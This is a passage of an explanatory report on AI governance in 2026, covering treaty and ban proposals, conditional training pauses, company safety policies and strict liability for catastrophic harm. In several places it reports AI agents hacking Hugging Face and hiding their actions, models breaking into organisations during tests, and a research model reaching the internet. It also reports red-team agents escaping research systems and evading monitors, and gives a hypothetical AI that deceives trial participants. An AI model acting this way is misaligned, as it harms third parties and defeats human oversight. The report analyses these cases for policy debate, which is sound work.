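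That is a reasonable answer if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it, but it is less persuasive about relations between countries. The United States and China could amend the treaty without any other member's consent, and a member that objected would have to give up its large chip clusters before it could leave. A country that never joined would find it hard to buy AI chips. Smaller countries would therefore depend heavily on the restraint of the two countries that had been racing to build the technology.

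### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. They outline a possible sequence of smaller steps, starting with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. The two governments would then open secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs before negotiating limits. The US-China incident channel resembles one of these early steps, but neither government has agreed to limit training.

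Other campaigners have asked for a ban with less detail about enforcement. In 2024 the London-based campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, which proposed that governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years, starting with national laws and then adding international institutions. Its rules relied more on what an AI system can do, and would have prohibited systems that can improve other AI systems or escape from the environment where they run. Like Altman's proposed capability threshold for licences, these rules would not go out of date but would be hard to apply before a system is trained.

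The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, is much shorter. It asks for a ban on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers could do so safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed it, according to the 2026 conference version of the treaty paper by Scher and colleagues. The statement's brevity probably helped it attract signatures, since people could sign without agreeing on a compute limit or on who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. For the same reason, the signatures are weak evidence of support for airstrikes on data centres or a ban on research.

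### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their "forthcoming" bill on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it on 23 September. The announcement cited the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their actions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

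The sponsors appear to have narrowed the definition of superintelligence in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which could arguably have covered models already on sale. The bill they later introduced covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government, a criterion close to the draft treaty's definition.

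The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, whereas the pause on other advanced AI would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its rules in place. The department would also monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

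The reported threshold for the pause, 10^25 operations, is ten times the treaty's cap. The sponsors' summaries do not mention limits on human research into better algorithms, so gains in efficiency would weaken that threshold too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The bill tries to address this through export controls and international agreements, which China could refuse to join.

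Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer who said he was speaking only for himself. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

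Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. A moratorium is easier to enforce than a training cap because construction sites are hard to hide, but companies could keep training larger models in their existing data centres.

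Both of Sanders's bills were pending on 4 December 2026, and no committee appears to have approved either. The new Democratic majorities may consider them more favorably if Sanders reintroduces them in 2027, but Trump could still veto them.

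## Conditional pauses in training

A developer can stop training a model without waiting for a treaty or a law. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked every AI company to stop immediately for at least six months. Other researchers preferred conditional pauses, which depend on a model's test results. No major company agreed to the six-month pause, but many promised conditional pauses. Anthropic, the first to do so, dropped the most important part of its promise in February 2026.

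### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not have affected most AI research or any product already on sale.

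The letter asked for an unconditional pause, so developers would have had to stop even if every test suggested that their next model was safe. The limit was also vague. The letter referred to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the FAQs to larger ones. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so a competitor could not be sure which of its own training runs the pause would cover.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a pause, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the companies did not pause. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, the same year. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from stopping. He also said he had never expected the letter to halt their work. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) credits it with starting a global debate about a pause, a more modest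 result but probably closer to what the organisers had hoped for.

### How a conditional pause works

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It would have to do four things:

- Describe the dangerous capability precisely enough to test for it.
- Test the model at set points during training, for example by comparing how well novices do with and without its help.
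- Specify the safeguards that such a model would need, such as security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the weights.
- Stop training if the model has the capability and the safeguards are not ready.

ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, promoted plans of this kind in September 2023 as "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published the first one that month. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched levels of capability with the protections each would require, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to update the policy regularly.

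In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made a similar promise in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each would define intolerable levels of risk and, as a last resort, would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. But the companies set these thresholds themselves and faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Holden Karnofsky gave these promises a more general name, "if-then commitments", in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that September. He presented them as a way to prepare for serious dangers without slowing AI down unnecessarily. They are much easier to accept than a six-month pause, because someone who doubts that AI will ever help novices build weapons can still agree to stop if it does. They also give companies a reason to work on safeguards early, since late safeguards would interrupt training.

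However, the promise is only as reliable as the tests. A developer may miss an ability its model has, and if it runs its own tests, it has an obvious interest in reassuring results. Promising to stop at a distant threshold is also easier than stopping when the threshold is near and a competitor is close behind.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's original policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment, according to Firstpost. The replacement depends partly on Anthropic's competitors, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause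 if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is a large change because the original promise applied whether a company was well ahead or in a close race, while the new one applies only when it is well ahead. An outsider would most want the promise to apply in a close race, because that is when a company has the strongest temptation to neglect safety, whereas a company that is well ahead can pause without losing much.

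Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it said it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now includes a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports and a procedure for outside reviews.

The argument from competition has some force, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But Anthropic also had serious competitors in September 2023, and it had just watched them ignore the Future of Life Institute's letter. Competition may well have become fiercer since, but outsiders gain little from a promise to stop if the company withdraws it once stopping would hurt its business.

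According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some have concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. That conclusion seems too strong. The policy was voluntary, and Anthropic had said from the start that it would revise it. Companies could still keep less demanding promises. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also signed, made no exception for competition, but each company sets its own thresholds, so it would be hard to prove that one had broken them.

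Anthropic adopted the conditional pause and dropped it after 29 months. By 8 July 2026 the company had issued four more versions of the policy.

### Why a company that pauses alone loses

Anthropic's argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In this version, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause. The table shows their payoffs for each outcome, with A's first.

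| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each get 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue even though both would be better off if both paused. Anthropic's original policy could have required it to pause while a competitor continued.

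A promise to pause only if the other company does can change the outcome. Suppose A makes this promise and B believes it. B can no longer expect a payoff of 4 from continuing while A pauses. It would get 3 if both pause and 1 if neither does, so it should pause. The promise must be hard to break, though, because once B has paused, A could get 4 by continuing.

In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The blog dismissed this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. That criticism would be unfair if there were only two companies, since the condition gives the other company a reason to pause. It is a better criticism with five or six, because one company's refusal releases all the others from their promises.

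The promise also fails if A cannot see whether B is still training. B could announce a pause, secretly keep training and get its payoff of 4 while A waits. A would expect this and refuse to pause.

Inspections do not have to be perfect to solve this problem. Let p be the probability that A catches B cheating early enough to resume its own training, in which case both get 1. B's expected payoff from cheating is then:

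4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

B gets 3 from pausing honestly, so cheating isn't worthwhile once p, the chance that A catches B, exceeds one third. If winning the race were worth 10 instead of 4, the expected payoff from cheating would be 10 − 9p, and A would need to catch B about 78 per cent of the time to deter it. Companies that expect the first superintelligence to give its owner enormous power therefore need much better inspections than companies competing for next year's customers.

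These payoffs assume that a developer wants to win even if its model is unsafe. A developer that expected an unsafe model to harm it too might value continuing alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then prefer to pause if its competitor did, and would need only reliable evidence that the competitor had stopped. Executives who believe that AI could kill everyone ought to see the choice this way, so verification might achieve more with them than it would in the standard version of the game.

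### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after their models had gained access to computers they were not supposed to reach. OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stopped for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

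| Company | What stopped | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Break-ins during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
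| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | More time for security and alignment |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to the same article. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days for the pause, so it started around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, so either that date is wrong or OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing.

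OpenAI used the pause to test whether teams of AI agents could break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded, finding previously unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found, cut off internet access for frontier training and improved its monitoring before it resumed. It said it had found no route that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors, which is a fairly limited assurance. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research separately reported a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

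Anthropic's November delay was different because, according to the company, no incident or suspected incident caused it. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company said it would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied with its security and safety work then. It had already used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general release of new ones.

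Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin in January, so only Anthropic can confirm the delay. The blog still argues that the schedule changed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Investors therefore saw new products arrive on time while a less visible project slipped.

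In all four cases the company itself decided when to stop and when to restart, apparently without a threshold published in advance. The pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop without waiting for its competitors. But they are weak evidence that either company would accept a long pause alone, because an 11-day pause gives a competitor much less of an advantage than a six-month one.

### Slowing down without stopping

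By September, some of these companies' leaders wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that capabilities were improving so fast that safety work needed time to catch up. He thought progress would still seem fast after a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN. Trump disagreed and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

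The agreement was of limited use because it did not settle how much each company should slow down or how the others would check. Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by proposing a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then repeat the process. METR had reported that month that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

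Amodei recommended a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself. If a developer finished a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of this work for about 12 per cent of that cycle, compared with 50 to 75 per cent for a wait of 60 to 90 days. The developer could still use its older models during the wait, so the actual slowdown would be smaller. Anthropic's rule exempts work on alignment and security, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which research qualifies.

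Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage quoted by Common Dreams. He does not want authoritarian governments to build advanced AI first, and he believes developers can build it safely. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would support resuming as slowly as possible without falling behind.

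Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks a slowdown in the United States alone would not be enough. Amodei seems to think it could be, although he also supports international cooperation. His plan is considerably more attractive if a year or two of extra safety work would be enough, since it does not require an agreement with China first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi raises a separate objection, that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race by racing to superintelligence itself, even though it hopes to set an example of responsible development that they will copy.

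The SAFE AI Act is the first bill in Congress to address the pace of development directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. The discussion draft would let the Commerce Department's testing division require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The division could also limit what goes into developing a model and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announcing the outline does not mention the idea.

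A legal limit would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down alone, because American competitors would have to slow down too. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, since models often improve quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. The draft lets the testing division decide whether to set a limit, so there might never be one.

Sanders and Casar's bill would leave less to officials. It would ban what Casar calls "AI building AI", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Its pause would last until the new AI department had hired all its staff, so Congress could prolong it by underfunding the department. SAFE has a different problem, an 18-month delay. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies might not face a limit on the pace of development until July 2028.

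## Strict liability for catastrophic harm

Unlike licences, treaties and pauses, liability law doesn't stop a developer before it does something dangerous, but the developer may have to pay if its model hurts someone. Some campaigners and legal scholars want developers to pay for a catastrophe even if they were careful. No government appears to have adopted that rule for AI, although a new European law on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, comes fairly close.

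### Three rules for one accident

Suppose a city uses a frontier model to run its water treatment plant. The model misreads a sensor, adds far too much chlorine, and 600 residents fall ill. The residents have no contract with the developer, so they would sue under tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than breaches of contract.

Under the ordinary rule of negligence, people harmed in an AI accident can win damages only if they prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. To do so, they must identify a precaution that would have prevented the accident. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that not building the model does not count as such a precaution.

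Under product liability, the residents would have to show that the model was defective, for example because its design was unreasonably dangerous. Lawyers often call this strict liability, since even a manufacturer that acted carefully may have to pay for a defective product. But a model that makes one serious mistake in ten million decisions may not be defective. American courts are also unsure whether a model is a product, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). A federal lawsuit in New York may help settle that question. The plaintiff claims that xAI's chatbot turned photographs of her into sexual images, and she accuses the company of negligence and three kinds of strict product liability (Stone, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, 2026).

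Under full strict liability, the residents would only have to prove that the model made them ill, without showing carelessness or a defect.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts already apply full strict liability to a few activities. If rubble from an explosion hits you, or a neighbour's pet tiger bites you, the person responsible must pay even if they took reasonable precautions (Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*). The doctrine covers uncommon activities that create a "highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everybody is careful, and it applies only to harm that results from what makes the activity dangerous. Judges decide which activities qualify, so a state court could extend the doctrine to AI without a new statute.

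AI only partly meets the first condition. Millions of people use AI models, but very few companies train frontier ones, so the doctrine fits training and release better than everyday use. It is harder to settle whether care can remove the danger. Developers would argue that tests and safeguards make their models reasonably safe, so negligence law is enough. If safeguards cannot do this, a court might ask why the activity is legal at all. Blasting is legal because it is useful and the damage from an accident is usually limited. Supporters of strict liability therefore have to argue that frontier AI is too dangerous for negligence law but still worth allowing, which is coherent but becomes harder to defend as the possible catastrophe gets larger.

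### Making near-misses expensive

Strict liability does little to deter a disaster too large for the developer to pay for, or human extinction, after which nobody could sue. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan 2024), Weil put the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. A developer whose model killed a million people would go bankrupt and leave most of the damages unpaid.

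*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes charging companies for catastrophic risks in advance through punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation to punish or deter. Weil would apply them to near-misses, in which a model does harm that the company can afford to compensate, but in a way that suggests it could have done far more. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The developer would compensate them for their injuries and also pay punitive damages for the risk that a similarly misaligned system could have caused a catastrophe.

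A simplified version of the calculation is:

award = (probability of the uncompensable harm × its size) ÷ probability of a compensable near-miss

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is about a million deaths at $10 million each. The expected harm is $10 million. If the chance of a near-miss is one in a thousand, the award after a near-miss would be:

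$10 million ÷ 0.001 = $10 billion

The award is so large because the company has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to pay it. Before release, the company's expected payment is $10 million, the same as the expected harm, so it should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk.

Weil gives a longer formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

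S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected uncompensable harm, or $10 million in the example. CP is that plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total expected compensable harm. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving the expected injury also halves that risk, and 0.2 if the risk falls by only 10 per cent. EA is the average elasticity for all compensable injuries. Dividing EP by EA gives more of the damages to victims whose injuries were most closely connected with the catastrophe.

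The simplified formula follows from Weil's if only one kind of near-miss is possible and CT is the harm expected before release. Suppose the near-miss would injure one patient, who would receive $5 million in compensation. If the chance of this is one in a thousand, CT is $5,000. CP divided by CT is then 1,000, the elasticities cancel, and the award is again $10 billion.

Weil's own example gives a much smaller figure. He writes that a company which created a one-in-a-million chance of extinction should pay a millionth of the value of extinction, spread across all its near-misses. He also says that estimating CT mostly means working out how much harm the system "has actually done". On that reading, CT is $5 million in the example and the award is $10 million. The company's expected payment before release would be $10,000, a thousandth of the expected harm. That would defeat Weil's stated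 aim of making companies expect to pay for roughly all the harm they expect to cause. The simplified formula fits that aim better than his example does, unless a near-miss is almost certain, when the two agree.

Current American law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges that no court has based them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to change this, because judges could not easily confine the change to AI.

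### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. The institute published it in July 2026 with a short explanation, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so that judges would not have to decide whether they are.

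The Act would apply to companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The threshold is in square brackets, which in a model bill usually means each state can choose its own. The frontier model must also be able to work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe. Customers, cloud providers, universities and most other businesses would be exempt, although victims could still sue them under existing law.

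Any of four kinds of harm would make the developer liable:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months

The city's 600 poisoned residents would qualify. The Act is considerably broader than its name suggests, because deaths and injuries can also add up over a year and across all of one developer's models, so 100 unrelated fatal accidents might count as a catastrophe.

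A developer could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful, or that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. It could still argue that its model did not cause the harm or that its contribution was too remote. If several frontier developers had worked on the model, victims could recover all their damages from one of them, which could then claim shares from the others. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years after release, but only for catastrophes that were reasonably foreseeable.

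The Act would also override contracts that move the cost to customers. For example, one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

The ARCH Act has no insurance requirement, so a developer could release a dangerous model without showing that it could pay for the consequences. The Act also has no punitive damages. Weil's framework includes both, along with strict liability, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk he gave in February. If the chlorine had made only five people ill before an engineer noticed, the Act would probably not apply, even if the city had come close to disaster. The Act therefore helps most with catastrophes that are large enough for it to apply but small enough for the developer to pay for. State attorneys general could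 also seek civil penalties, capped at $5 million per violation unless critical infrastructure was involved.

### When the developer cannot pay

Weil's near-miss awards can be more than a company can pay, which is the problem they are meant to solve. If extinction costs $10 million for each of eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected cost of $80 billion. If the chance of a near-miss is one in a thousand, the award would have to be $80 trillion to match that expected cost, and no company could pay it. The threat of bankruptcy would still make a company more careful, but the company would not account for the full expected cost of the risk.

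Compulsory insurance is a better answer to this. Weil would require developers to buy a policy before training or releasing a model, with more coverage for more dangerous models. The developer would have to persuade an insurer that its model was safe enough to cover at an affordable price. Insurers tend to be cautious, so the requirement would also restrain executives who do not believe in catastrophic risk. Weil suggests that a licensing agency could set the amount of coverage instead of approving or rejecting a model. In practice, the insurer might decide whether the public gets the model, and it would probably refuse to cover the largest risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that commercial insurers cannot cover existential risks.

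*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a compromise borrowed from the nuclear industry, in which AI developers face strict liability up to a fixed limit and victims can sue only the developer. A cap gives insurers a maximum loss to plan for. The paper answers the objection that a cap encourages recklessness above the limit by arguing that a company's ability to pay already limits its liability. That is true of a small company, but a very rich one could pay far more than $10 billion from its own funds, so the level of the cap would matter a great deal.

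Shared residual liability would make more money available to victims by requiring competing developers to collectively pay whatever the responsible company could not. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators could estimate from its compute and AI revenue (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Each would then have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. However, compute and revenue mostly measure size, so a careful large developer might pay more than a careless small one. The additional money would also be limited, since Weil estimates that making several parties jointly liable increases the amount victims can recover by less than a factor of ten.

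The other proposal is for the government to act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that this would produce less litigation than Weil's punitive damages and make it clearer to companies which dangers to reduce. Companies would also pay before anything went wrong. But somebody would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to set the premium.

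### Causation, juries and useful work

Under strict liability, plaintiffs must still prove causation. In the water plant example, investigators could probably tell from the model's logs what happened. Causation would be much harder to prove for a biological attack, because a terrorist might have used a model, a textbook and a friend's advice, and the developer would argue that the attack would have happened without its model. The ARCH Act makes developers liable for harm "caused by" a frontier model but does not define the phrase, so courts would have to decide how much help from a model counts as causing the harm. Weil replies that AI harms are at least easier to trace than climate damage, to which everybody contributes, which is a fair point about accidents but less convincing for misuse.

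Courts might also be bad at estimating risks that never materialised. Experts for each side would give a jury very different probabilities, and raising the estimate from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand would multiply the award by ten. Weil thinks juries only need to be right on average, since companies respond to the payment they expect. But jurors who have just heard about a frightening near-miss may well overestimate how likely the disaster was, and errors that lean in one direction would not average out. In a piece republished by the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of how large that risk is. He is right, but a regulator can revise one estimate for the whole industry, whereas different juries could reach different estimates for the same model.

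The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting the jury's discretion with a fixed formula that raises damages for each warning sign in a case. Weil considers this formula arbitrary but would welcome a better one. Even a good formula might produce unconstitutional awards, because due process limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. Punitive damages of $10 billion on top of $5 million in compensation would be a ratio of 2,000 to one.

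Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard tort law as a "gap-filler" until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, mainly because liability directly addresses what he sees as the core problem, that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. He also told Filan that even the leading companies do not yet know how to build safe systems, so he would not rely on a regulator to prescribe the right steps. Liability leaves that problem to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and gives them a reason to solve it. This is a strong argument while safety methods are uncertain, but it assumes that smaller accidents will come before a catastrophe. Weil concedes that his framework would not work very well if companies expected few such warnings. A company might also learn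 to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely.

Developers would object that liability discourages useful work. A company would pay for all the harm its model caused but receive only part of the benefit, since much of the value of a new drug, for example, goes to patients. It might therefore withhold a model that would do more good than harm. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* gives this as a reason to keep premiums affordable. The ARCH Act limits the problem by excluding smaller harms, but developers would still find it difficult to publish weights if they remained liable for five years for what strangers did with them. Weil intends some delay. He would want a company that saw a one-in-a-million chance of its model causing extinction to wait six months for better safety tools.

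### What Europe did

The European Parliament asked in October 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission responded in September 2022 by proposing the AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved fault, a court could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would not have introduced strict liability, although some accounts treat its withdrawal as the end of strict liability for AI in Europe.

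The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, is stricter. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects even if it was not careless. It will cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must still prove a defect, their damage and the link between them, although courts can presume some of these when the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove.

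Several limits make the directive a poor substitute for the ARCH Act. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital that lost its computer systems could not. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. And unless a member state decides otherwise, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A frontier developer could use that defence if its model behaved in a way nobody had seen before, but the ARCH Act would not allow it.

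### Bills in the United States

American politicians have proposed several liability rules. The table gives their standards and their status on 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | When a company would be liable | Truly strict? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | A frontier model causes a catastrophe | Yes | Model bill; apparently no state has taken it up |
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise or a defective product | Only for defective products | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
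| Trump America AI Act | Negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty | In part | Discussion draft from March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reckless hacking by an agent, or a developer's failure to provide reasonable safeguards | No | Announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | An AI agent harms a third party | Unclear | Draft from October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act, liability title | A model takes unintended action against a third party | Possibly | Discussion draft |
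| Vermont H.792 | A developer fails to take reasonable care | No | Sent to committee in January 2026 |

Hawley has supported two liability standards. He cosponsored the AI LEAD Act with Durbin, and PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing under it, including that a product was dangerous when sold. On 1 October 2026, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the main federal hacking law to AI agents. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

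Krishnan (2026) writes in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley was pushing for "strict developer liability" at a Senate hearing the day before. Hawley did say that companies should pay for faulty products, but he described his own legislation as covering agents that companies design "in a reckless fashion" (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). The bill itself holds developers to a standard of reasonable safeguards. A company that took proper precautions would escape liability under either test. The prospect of prison may still frighten executives more than a strict civil claim that an insurer would pay.

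The Trump America AI Act, a draft of almost 300 pages by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, includes strict liability claims. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) describes the bill as moving AI law towards product liability. The claims would cover financial and reputational harm as well as injury, so catastrophes would be a small part of what they cover.

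Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm. That could mean strict liability, or only a lighter burden of proof like the one the EU abandoned. The SAFE draft's liability title looks somewhat closer to strict liability, because Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe it as covering a model's unintended actions, without mentioning carelessness. But it would be strict only if a developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

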